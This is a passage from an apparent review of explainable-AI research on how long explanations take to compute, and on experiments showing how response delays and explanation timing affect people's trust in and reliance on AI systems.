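| Perceptual | Seconds | The car has detected a pedestrian |
| Behavioural | Seconds to minutes | Why the car is planning a different route |
| Post-trip | Minutes to years | What happened at critical moments of the journey |

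In the shortest band, a warning sound can be useful within milliseconds, but a passenger can't take in a reason that fast. If the car has already braked, the reason comes too late to affect the decision to brake, although it may reassure the passenger or prepare a backup driver for what comes next.

Run time matters most to a driver in the perceptual band. A driver taking over from an automated car usually has only a few seconds to notice the request, understand the situation and steer. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with 4 seconds' warning reacted faster than those with 7, but took over less well. If the car computed an explanation before giving the warning, the driver would have less time to take over.

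They also describe a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. If the car had displayed a message that the limit was 85 and it was speeding up, someone in the car might have noticed the error and stopped it. At 35 mph a car covers about 16 metres a second, so a message that took three seconds to compute would appear about 47 metres further down the road, when the car was already going faster.

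In medicine, waiting for an explanation can also harm the patient. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* gives preventing medical errors at the bedside as an example of a decision that people must make in a relatively short time, but does not specify how short. Suppose a system warns a nurse that a dose is dangerously high, and the explanation would show that the system had used an outdated weight for the patient. If the explanation takes ten minutes, the nurse must either delay a drug that the patient may need or give it without knowing the reason for the warning. A doctor choosing between treatments for next month could easily wait ten minutes.

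Explanations in conversation must also come quickly, although less is at stake. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a robot that took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate an explanation, according to informal measurements. Its developers consider this acceptable for explanations after the event but a problem for live dialogue. According to Nielsen's guidelines, attention is likely to drift after about 10 seconds. The developers think a smaller or compressed language model would cut the delay considerably.

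### Are post-hoc explanations too slow for people?

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, argue that post-hoc explanations often come too late. They say that whenever a person uses a model's predictions directly to make a decision, explanations should take seconds and "not tens of minutes". Post-hoc methods often take that long, so users, students and patients can't consider the explanation alongside the prediction.

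Swamy and colleagues' premise about run times is too broad, and they give no timings to support it. Such waits do happen, as LEMNA shows, but many post-hoc methods finish in well under a second. Even the slow SHAP explanations that Wang and colleagues timed took about 90 seconds on average.

An explanation that takes tens of minutes is sometimes fast enough. A student who is stuck on an online exercise needs help within seconds. But if a model predicts in the third week of term that a student will fail the course, the teacher has days to decide what to do, and a 20-minute explanation would be fine. In both cases a person uses a prediction to make a decision, so the run-time requirement should depend on how long that person has to decide, not on whether a person is involved.

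Swamy and colleagues propose two alternatives to post-hoc explanation. One compares snapshots of a language model during training to show which skills the model learned and when, so that developers can create new training data for its weaknesses. This is slow, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't real-time, but developers don't need it to be. The other is a neural network that selects a few features, or groups of features, for each case and uses only those. The explanation then arrives with the prediction and has almost no run time of its own. However, this approach requires building a new model, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing one.

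They have stronger arguments against post-hoc methods, especially that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, a problem that faster computers won't solve.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) sets a looser requirement. It reviews 57 articles and proposes ten properties that privacy-preserving explanations should have. One is an acceptable run time, meaning that privacy protections shouldn't make explanations too slow to be effective for the task. The paper gives no numerical limit, but it applies the requirement both to a customer whose loan the bank has refused and to a developer who is fixing a reported error. Including the developer is sensible because someone who tries one fix after another needs to see each result quickly, even though debugging as a whole can wait.

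Allana and colleagues list compliance with AI and privacy law as a separate property. That makes sense, because an explanation could comply with those laws but arrive too late to be useful, or arrive instantly but unlawfully reveal the applicant's salary to someone else.

### Acting first and explaining later

Many systems serve some users who need an explanation immediately and others who can wait, so a single method rarely suits everyone. At the bank, Mestre and colleagues recommend three levels of explanation. Every payment gets a quick SHAP explanation. When a cardholder disputes a blocked payment or an analyst reviews it, the system also generates a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have changed the outcome, such as a smaller amount. Auditors get the weekly rules.

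Mestre and colleagues put the counterfactuals at about 100 milliseconds each and check that this fits within the 200-millisecond limit. Counterfactuals for disputes hardly need to meet that limit, because a cardholder can only dispute a payment after the bank has blocked it. They expect only 2 to 5 percent of blocked payments to need a counterfactual, at most about 200 a day. Even at a minute each, one processor could produce these in under three and a half hours, so the bank could use a slower method for disputes if it gave better explanations.

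Another option is to do the slow part in advance. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering that also has 200 milliseconds for each decision. The usual methods for explaining its type of model take far too long because they search through many possible explanations for every case, so the developers use an amortised explainer. They prefer to give investigators statements such as "removing these two payments would bring the score below the threshold", because an investigator can check this against the account. This approach may save time on reading and acting, the last two terms of the rule, as well as on the first.

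If no method is fast enough, it may be possible to extend the decision window. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) proposes this for defending networks of connected devices. If a security camera suddenly starts sending suspicious traffic, the system limits its connection immediately and computes the explanation in parallel. An administrator then uses the explanation to decide whether to confirm, narrow, extend or undo the restriction. The proposal is only a design so far, and it depends on the first action being cautious and reversible. Limiting a camera's connection for a few minutes does little harm, but the approach would not suit an action that can't be undone, such as swerving a car.

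## Experiments that delay a system's answer

Even an explanation that arrives in time to inform a decision can keep the user waiting, and the wait itself might change how much they trust the system. In most experiments on this question, researchers vary the response latency by making a system answer quickly in some cases and slowly in others. They then ask people what they think of the answers or observe what people do with them.

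The results conflict. In one large set of experiments, people judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate than its quick ones. In some other experiments, slower answers seemed more thoughtful to people, and in others a slower system helped them tell good advice from bad.

### Forecasts described as slow

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In Study 1, 304 people recruited online imagined working in university admissions and predicting how well applicants would do. In Study 2, another 302 imagined forecasting sales for a consumer goods company. In both studies, about half of the participants consulted a colleague, and the rest consulted a statistical algorithm called StatCast.

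Participants read descriptions of six predictions, three quick and three slow, without having to wait for any of them. The researchers described the quick predictions as coming "immediately" or "straight away", and the slow ones as coming "after a long pause" or "after some time". Participants didn't see the predictions themselves in Study 1, but in Study 2 they saw each one as a number of boxes, which the researchers had picked at random.

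Participants rated the accuracy of each prediction on a seven-point scale. They rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones when the predictions came from a colleague, and as less accurate when they came from an algorithm. They also said they would be more likely to use a colleague's slow predictions and an algorithm's quick ones.

The effects for the algorithm were small. Efendić and colleagues reported 0.11 in Study 1 and 0.14 in Study 2, on a measure that divides the average gap between a person's ratings by how much that gap varies from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The published figures may be slightly too low, because they seem to be based on the size of the whole sample instead of the group that consulted the algorithm. Using the size of that group gives about 0.17 and 0.20. At 0.20, only about 58 people in 100 would rate the quick predictions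 higher, if the gaps follow a bell curve.

To find out why, the researchers asked the 486 participants in Study 3 how much effort the colleague or algorithm had made, and whether predicting sales was easy or difficult for it. Among those who answered about a person, 81 percent said it was difficult, while 79 percent of those who answered about an algorithm said it was easy. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but perceived effort was associated with higher accuracy ratings only for the colleague. The colleague's slow predictions scored 4.85 for accuracy and the quick ones 3.34. The algorithm's slow predictions scored slightly lower than its quick ones, at 4.69 and 4.91.

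This explains why the algorithm's slow predictions weren't rated higher than its quick ones, but not why they were rated lower. If people ignored a machine's effort, both should have scored the same. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of bugs, an idea they leave to future research. The question's wording may also have contributed. Participants in Study 3 rated accuracy "given" the algorithm's "delayed" or "quick" response time, which implies that speed should matter. The researchers report similar results in other studies without this wording.

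They then varied the difficulty directly in two experiments with 100 participants each. The colleague or algorithm had nine or ten pieces of information about a student or employee for an easy prediction, and only one or two for a difficult one. When the prediction was difficult, participants judged slow answers to be more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, they judged slow answers to be less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no difference in the other.

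Difficulty did not fully explain the results, though. Slowness still counted more in favour of colleagues than of algorithms, and speed had no statistically significant effect for algorithms alone in either experiment. In a further study, which Efendić and colleagues report only in their supplementary material, participants rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

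### From ratings to choices

Rating an imaginary forecast has no consequences, so in Study 7 the researchers added a small amount of money. They showed 200 people, half in Britain and half in the United States, an algorithm's predictions for 12 real football matches in England's second division. This time they gave the speed in seconds, between 0.9 and 2.9 for a quick prediction and between 10.9 and 12.9 for a slow one. They assigned the times at random, so speed was unrelated to whether a prediction was right.

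Each participant chose three predictions and earned five pence for every one that came true. Quick predictions made up 63.5 percent of the choices, compared with the 50 percent expected if speed had made no difference. The preference was stronger among Americans (68 percent) than among Britons (59 percent), who knew the league better. People may therefore rely more on speed when they know less about the subject.

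This is the closest that Efendić and colleagues came to measuring reliance. But favouring quick predictions had no downside for the participants, because the speeds were random. Someone with no opinion about two matches could have used speed to choose between them. That is a weaker reaction than rejecting advice they would otherwise have taken.

In Study 6, the researchers asked 200 people how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague instead. The average answer was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a quick one. A separate group of 50, who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54. The difference seems to come from slow predictions putting people off rather than quick ones attracting them, although a group of 50 gives only a rough baseline. If so, speeding up a system that users already find quick enough would gain little trust.

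### Using the wait to think

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of online and in-person experiments in which participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. The experiments varied how long participants waited for the advice, and each person experienced only one speed. Participants followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the advice came more slowly.

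A slower algorithm can improve users' judgement of when to follow its advice without much increasing their trust in it. Suppose people follow a quick algorithm's advice 60 percent of the time if the algorithm is good and 50 percent of the time if it is bad, but follow a slower algorithm's advice 70 and 45 percent of the time. The difference grows from 10 points to 25, so reliance is better calibrated, but average reliance rises only from 55 to 57.5 percent. A researcher who tested only the good algorithm would conclude that slowness increases reliance, while one who tested only the bad algorithm would conclude that it reduces reliance.

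Efendić and colleagues could not have found this effect, because their participants had little or no way to judge a forecast's quality. Park's participants could look at the picture and form their own view. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their way of estimating with the algorithm's. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) presents this chance for deliberate thinking as the main benefit of slower systems.

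Park and colleagues suggest that a slower response might be worthwhile for important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. But parole decisions are very different from simple visual tasks. A parole officer can't tell from a file whether a prisoner will reoffend, so extra seconds may not help much unless the officer has something useful to check.

Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) found a more general benefit from slowness in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*. They gave 116 students advice from an AI system, with money at stake. The AI responded either quickly or slowly, and the tasks called for either intuitive or careful thinking. In both kinds of task, longer response times went with less algorithm aversion (reluctance to take an algorithm's advice). This contradicts Efendić and colleagues fairly directly. However, each of the four combinations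 of speed and task had only about 29 students, and less aversion is an improvement only if the advice is good.

### Chatbots that take 2, 9 or 20 seconds

People can judge a chatbot's answer partly by reading it. Tan and colleagues had 240 American adults use a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. About half used it for creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others for advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer, and each participant had the same wait throughout. Once an answer began, it appeared at the same pace for everyone.

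The answers differed from person to person, but the same model generated them in the same way at every wait. Differences in the ratings should therefore come from the wait. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after finishing all their tasks:

| Rating | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |

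Usefulness was also higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 seconds (6.19). The length of the wait had no statistically significant effect on trustworthiness, which participants rated with the single statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant".

Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, which raises the odds that at least one would differ by chance. A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by seven, giving about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness only just meets that threshold, and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) does not.

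The result for trust makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one. There were about 80 people at each wait. If their trust ratings varied by roughly one point, as several of the other ratings did, these are the approximate chances of detecting a real gap between two of the waits:

| Real gap in trust, out of 7 | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 in 4 |
| 0.33 points (the gap in thoughtfulness) | 1 in 2 |
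| 0.44 points | 4 in 5 |
| 1 point | Almost certain |

If waiting changed trust as much as it changed thoughtfulness, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting it. Tan and colleagues had planned for at least 211 participants, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a conventional medium-sized effect. Average trust was also already around 6 out of 7, which left little room for it to rise.

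Tan and colleagues excluded 63 of the 309 participants with usable records because their typical wait was more than 20 percent over the target. This kept the three waits distinct, but excluding a fifth of participants after random assignment always risks making the groups differ in other ways. A 20 percent margin is only 0.4 seconds for a 2-second wait and 4 seconds for a 20-second wait, so the same network problem was more likely to remove someone from the 2-second group. If people with slow connections are more patient, for example, the rule could have left the 2-second group less patient than the others.

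Participants' comments suggest that a wait can affect people in opposite ways. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14 percent suspected a technical problem. One participant in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had dropped. Suspicion of a problem was most common at the longest wait, so a delay much longer than 20 seconds might well reduce trust.

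### Giving a reason for the speed

If people can read a delay as either thought or malfunction, telling them what the system is doing might help. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested this in *Explaining the Wait* with 194 people, who each watched a short video of somebody asking a chatbot about astronomy. In some videos the chatbot answered almost instantly, typically in about 0.3 seconds. In others the delay increased with the length and complexity of the answer, and a typical reply took about 3.9 seconds.

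Some participants also saw a message before each answer. The instant chatbot's message said that it was searching its knowledge base for the best match. The delayed chatbot's message said that it was using the question as a prompt to generate an answer from its latest AI model. These were the average trust ratings, out of 7:

| Chatbot | No message | With message |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.58 | 6.04 |
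| Delayed | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The message raised trust in the instant chatbot but made no significant difference for the delayed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people now expect a chatbot to take time to generate an answer, so only an instant reply needs explaining.

However, neither message mentioned speed, and they differed in more than the speed they could explain. A "knowledge base" may sound like a collection of checked facts, while an "AI model" may remind people that chatbots make things up. To separate the effect of these associations from the effect of explaining the speed, researchers would also need to show the knowledge-base message with delayed answers.

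Averaged over both versions, speed made no significant difference to trust. Without a message, people seemed to trust the delayed chatbot more. Zhang and colleagues report this difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.044. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if speed had no effect. They used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.09, which is not significant.

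The experiment was also a weak test of the effects of waiting, because participants were watching someone else's conversation and rated even the delayed chatbot as fairly fast (5.65 out of 7 for speed).

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. For two of the three groups, the chatbot displayed its "thinking" for five seconds before giving advice. One of these groups saw a statement about offering empathy, and the other saw a statement about relying on evidence and expertise. The third group saw no thinking and had no five-second pause.

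On a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", the chatbot scored 72 with the expertise statement, 65 with the empathy statement and 62 with neither. Only the difference between the expertise statement and neither was statistically significant. One of the scale's four questions was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The higher score with the expertise statement may therefore reflect feeling understood more than trusting the advice.

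The design also doesn't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the text shown during it, because no group waited five seconds with a blank screen. The wait alone is unlikely to account for the whole gain, since the empathy group waited just as long and gained much less. Some participants valued the time itself, and one said the processing gave them confidence. Another was irritated that it took too long, and some were disappointed when a promising display led to basic advice.

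Cox and colleagues had GPT-4o write the displayed thinking separately from the advice, as statements about the chatbot's values and intentions. These statements didn't explain why the chatbot recommended one thing over another, so they weren't explanations in the sense of explainable AI.

### Evidence from everyday use

Participants in experiments may put up with waits that would annoy them elsewhere. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. When a chatbot had already answered the same question, the site randomly either reused the old answer or had the chatbot write a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the chatbot wrote them, while reused answers appeared in full within a fraction of a second.

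Visitors voted for the instant answers much less often. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had seen in both forms. Excluding ties, the same text won 57 percent of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Visitors also rated the instant versions less complete and more superficial, and more often called them incorrect.

The two versions differed in how the text appeared as well as in how long it took, so the result doesn't show that people prefer slower answers. To isolate the effect of time, Chen and colleagues compared answers that appeared gradually in 324,029 conversations, some of which had slowed down because the companies running the models were busy. Slower answers did not win noticeably more often. The data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

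Each doubling of the first wait cut the chance that a person asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Tan and colleagues found no such change in how often people prompted the chatbot, but their participants were paid and had tasks to finish. Chen and colleagues didn't assign the slowdowns at random, and a vote for the better of two answers doesn't measure trust in either chatbot. Still, their results suggest that some of the apparent benefit of slowness in other studies comes from people judging answers less favorably when they appear all at once.

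### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the experiments used different measures. People can find an answer more thoughtful without finding it more trustworthy, and they can become better at spotting bad advice without trusting the system more. None of the chatbot experiments clearly shows that a longer wait alone raised or lowered trust. But differences in measurement can't explain why slowness counted against forecasting algorithms in most of the studies by Efendić and colleagues, but in favour of the AI advice that Lebedeva and colleagues tested.

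The experiments also differed in how people learned about the speed, and in whether each person could compare a quick answer with a slow one:

| Experiment | How people learned the speed | Speeds each person met | Result of slower answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues, Studies 1 to 3 | Descriptions in words | Both | Algorithm seemed less accurate |
| Efendić and colleagues, Study 5 | Descriptions in words | One | Algorithm's predictions seemed worse |
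| Efendić and colleagues, Study 7 | Number of seconds | Both | Predictions seemed worse and people chose them less |
| Park and colleagues | Waiting | One | People followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less |
| Tan and colleagues | Waiting | One | Answers seemed more thoughtful, with no clear change in trust |
| Zhang and colleagues | Watching a video | One | No clear change in trust |

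Perceived difficulty may explain several of these results. People may think that advising someone on a career change is harder for a computer than forecasting sales, so a pause would look like worthwhile effort. The same could be true of Park's visual tasks, since Efendić and colleagues cite image recognition as easy for people but hard for algorithms. But if difficulty were the only factor, slowness should have made both good and bad algorithms look better. Park's participants followed the bad ones somewhat less when they were slow, which fits better with participants having used the time to think. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues asked participants how hard they thought the task was for the chatbot.

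The effect of a delay probably also depends on whether people can compare trials. A person who sees both a two-second prediction and a twelve-second one has an obvious reason to call the longer one slow. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each person saw in their mixed-speed studies, the algorithm's speed made no difference.

Study 5 seems to count against this explanation. Its 236 participants each saw either only quick or only slow football predictions, and the slow group still gave lower ratings, by 0.44 points on the first prediction and 0.78 on the twelfth. But these participants read phrases such as "with a substantial lag" and "after an extensive delay". Such phrases already imply a comparison with how long the algorithm should have taken, whereas someone who waits nine seconds has to decide whether that is long.

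Efendić and colleagues never tested neutral descriptions on people who saw only one speed, and they never made anyone wait. Their results may therefore reflect how people react to being told that an algorithm is slow more than how they react to waiting for it. Users of some real systems also learn that the system is slow, for instance from a progress bar that overruns its estimate.

Direct comparison may also have influenced people's preferences in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025). The 54 participants compared three virtual agents that responded at different speeds. Most said they would use the fastest, and they tended to reject the slowest. The researchers hadn't told them that the speeds differed.

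Expectations could explain some of the difference between forecasts and chatbots. Most participants in Study 3 thought forecasting was easy for an algorithm, so a delay may have looked like a fault. Chatbot users are used to watching answers appear gradually, and several companies now offer slower modes that are supposed to give better answers, so an instant block of text seems odd to these users. Tan and colleagues expect such impressions to change as people get used to faster models, so the 2-second answers that seemed less thoughtful in their experiment might seem normal in a few years.

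**The type of system** is hard to separate from people's expectations. A forecast is often a bare number, so people have little to judge except where it came from and how long it took, while a chatbot's answer gives them other clues. The forecasting studies are also older than the chatbot studies, so people's habits may have changed in between. A useful experiment would show the same forecast as a number to some people and as a paragraph to others, after real waits of the same lengths.

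Whether participants were told about a delay or experienced it seems to be the most promising explanation for the mixed results, because it separates the studies in which slowness hurt from those in which it helped or did nothing. This remains a guess until someone compares described and experienced delays directly, using the same task and the same measure of trust.

### Waiting for the answer, not the explanation

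These experiments all vary how long people wait for an answer, or how long people think a system took to produce one. None of them gives people the answer straight away and then delays a separate explanation.

A loan officer who sees "refuse" at once and gets the feature attribution 40 seconds later can make up their mind before it arrives, or stop waiting. The delay might affect only the officer's opinion of the explanation tool, not their trust in the credit model. It might also make them suspicious if the system seems to have come up with the reasons afterwards.

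Study 3 also cannot show whether a slow explanation would seem careful or faulty, because the researchers asked how hard it was for an algorithm to make a forecast, not how hard it was to explain one.

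## Experiments that change when the explanation is shown

Experiments that vary when the explanation is shown come closer to the loan officer's situation. Several compare an explanation given before an action with one given afterwards, and a slow method can delay an explanation until after the action.

Suppose a self-driving car decides to change lanes nine seconds before it does so. If the explanation takes two seconds to compute, the passenger hears it seven seconds before the lane change, but if it takes ten seconds, the passenger hears it one second after.

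### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, compared almost exactly these two moments. Their 32 participants sat in a real Nissan Versa surrounded by screens while a simulated car did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route. The drives differed in what the passenger heard:

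- no explanation
- an explanation 7 seconds before the car acted, such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"
- an explanation within 1 second after the car acted
- an explanation of what the car planned to do, followed 7 seconds later by a request for permission

On a questionnaire after each drive, participants reported significantly more trust in the car when it explained itself before acting than on any of the other three drives. When the researchers averaged the early and late explanations and compared them with no explanation, they found no significant difference (p = 0.48). In this experiment, explaining raised trust only when the explanation came before the action.

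At the end, participants also ranked the four drives by trust, and here the permission request ranked about as high as the early explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire, which asks about qualities such as competence, may not match what people mean by trust. A car that asks permission may seem less capable, and participants did rate it as less intelligent than the car that explained its plan and went ahead.

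Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. One sentence in the paper's discussion says early explanations lowered both, but the measurements don't support that claim.

One problem with treating the trust result as an effect of the explanation's timing is that an early explanation is also a warning. The message "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." gives the passenger both a warning and a reason, and no drive included a warning without a reason. If people trusted the car more because it didn't startle them, a car with a slow explanation method could announce the manoeuvre on time, give the reason later and lose little trust.

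The other problem is that the drives contained different events. On the drive with late explanations, a truck ahead stopped abruptly and the car changed lanes twice. On the drive with early explanations, the car slowed down for an oversized vehicle. Some passengers may have trusted the car less after the truck stopped, regardless of when the explanation came.

The car also never made a bad decision, so the extra trust was deserved. The experiment can't show whether an early explanation would help a passenger notice a mistake.

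Older driving studies fit the same pattern. Du and colleagues cite three in which the car gave an explanation before acting and people trusted or accepted it more. In another, by Körber and colleagues, the explanation came after the car had signalled the driver to take over. This explanation didn't significantly raise trust, although people felt they understood the system better. The studies used cars with different levels of automation and different kinds of explanation, so timing is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

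Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021), in *From the Head or the Heart?*, list a two-page 2018 paper by Haspiel and colleagues among the studies in which explanations increased trust in automated vehicles. Six of the 2018 paper's seven authors also worked on the 2019 experiment, so it is not independent support. Zhang, Yang and Robert also proposed an experiment on whether timing affects trust based on reasons differently from trust based on feelings. Its results could help show whether a late explanation makes people judge the car less trustworthy or just leaves them uneasy.

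### Explaining twice

In *When to Explain?* (2024), 303 people received explanations before, after, or at both times, from AI systems that did or didn't show bias. Early explanations seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and later ones seemed preferable when it wasn't. Giving both tended to raise "perceived trust calibration" in either case, despite concerns about repetition.

Perceived calibration is a person's own impression of how well their trust matches the system's reliability. It is weaker evidence than a direct measure of calibrated trust, because someone can feel appropriately cautious and still accept wrong advice.

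The advantage of early explanations for biased systems is plausible, since a warning is more useful before people have formed an opinion. But run time affects only some early explanations. A bank can write a general account of how its credit model works months before anyone applies for a loan, but it can compute a feature attribution for a refusal only after the model has refused somebody. A bank with a slow explainer could therefore still give applicants the general account at the start and the reasons for a refusal later.

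### Making people wait on purpose

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick, automatic decisions. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much each one would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it was in flavour. The AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time.

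Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs worked differently:

- In the "wait" design, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, and then the suggestion and explanation together.
- In the "on demand" design, they had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- In the "update" design, they made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their mind.

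The first three rows of the table are about picking the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust, out of 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

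The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter, but on questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. Trust and liking were slightly lower with the forcing designs, but not significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues report these results for the three forcing designs combined. They found no significant differences among the designs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 30-second wait achieved by itself. Because the wait delayed both the suggestion and the explanation, it tested response latency, much like the slow algorithm of Park and colleagues that inspired it.

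Buçinca and colleagues divided participants at the median by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The half who enjoy it more reported less trust with the forcing designs, but also showed the clearest drop in overreliance. Their trust fell from 3.89 with the ordinary designs to 3.56 with the forcing designs, and their liking fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while they followed the AI's mistakes in 57 percent of cases instead of 77. Among the others, trust stayed at 3.93, and a drop in overreliance from 50 to 37 percent was not statistically significant.

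Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, added a pause after the AI's advice. Participants answered 30 two-option science questions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which option was correct, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The researchers added delays only when trust was very high or low. Participants whose last trust rating was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. Those whose last rating was below 5 saw an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice appeared.

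The pause after the advice reduced overreliance and improved accuracy among people with high trust. The thinking message did not help people with low trust, who tended to reject good advice. Because the two groups got different waits, the difference in results could come from the timing of the wait or from how much people already trusted the AI. Trying both waits on both groups would separate the two effects.

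Participants in this experiment saw no explanations, but it still suggests a use for slow ones. If the loan officer sees "refuse" immediately but can't confirm it until the reasons arrive ten seconds later, the run time works as a forced pause. Otherwise, the officer may decide before the reasons arrive.

Many people would probably not wait for a delayed explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. Half of the final choices took less than about six seconds. An explanation shown ten seconds after the suggestion would have come too late for most of the final choices, unless people had waited because they knew it was coming.

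Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw it, 87 percent didn't follow it. In all these cases the AI had agreed with the person's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across all tasks, people spent about 46 percent less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A late explanation may therefore matter most when the system disagrees with its user.

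### When people have already decided

Waiting for an explanation gives people time to commit to their own answer, which can make them harder to correct. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. In three experiments, they compared advice shown alongside the photographs with advice or extra information shown later.

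One of these experiments comes closer than the others to testing explanation delay. Its 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict on a pair of faces immediately. A score showing how similar the AI had found the faces appeared either with the verdict or only when the participant pressed a key.

Overall performance didn't differ significantly between the two versions. When people had to ask for the score, they did so in only 12.6 percent of cases, and in those cases they followed the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they already doubted the verdict, so the timing may not have caused the lower agreement.

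Even this experiment doesn't test run time, because participants chose whether to see the score and the researchers set no wait after they asked for it. The score is also a single percentage, which explains very little about why two faces match.

In another experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict itself, which they did in 26.5 percent of cases. They tended to follow it when they asked. But they also made more mistakes when the AI was right and they hadn't asked, so overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict was always shown.

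The last experiment, with 86 people, compared immediate advice with a version in which people decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. These are the errors per 1,000 decisions, calculated from the published percentages:

| Type of error | Advice at once | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Followed wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
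| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Late advice reduced the number of times people followed a wrong verdict, but it left 19 mistakes per 1,000 that nothing in the system could catch, because the person and the AI had both made them.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance. The table shows fewer rejections of correct advice when it came late, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion, because late advice appeared much less often. People rejected correct advice 41 percent of the time when it appeared after they had decided the opposite, and only about 6 percent of the time when it appeared with the photographs. Much of that gap must come from late advice appearing only when the person already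 disagreed, so the gap isn't a clean measure of stubbornness.

People were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. A loan officer who has already settled on an answer could show the same resistance to an explanation, which might then have to be more persuasive to have the same effect as one shown earlier.

### When the user is short of time

Participants in most of these experiments could take as long as they liked. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when they can't. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. It always gave its recommendation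 and explanation together.

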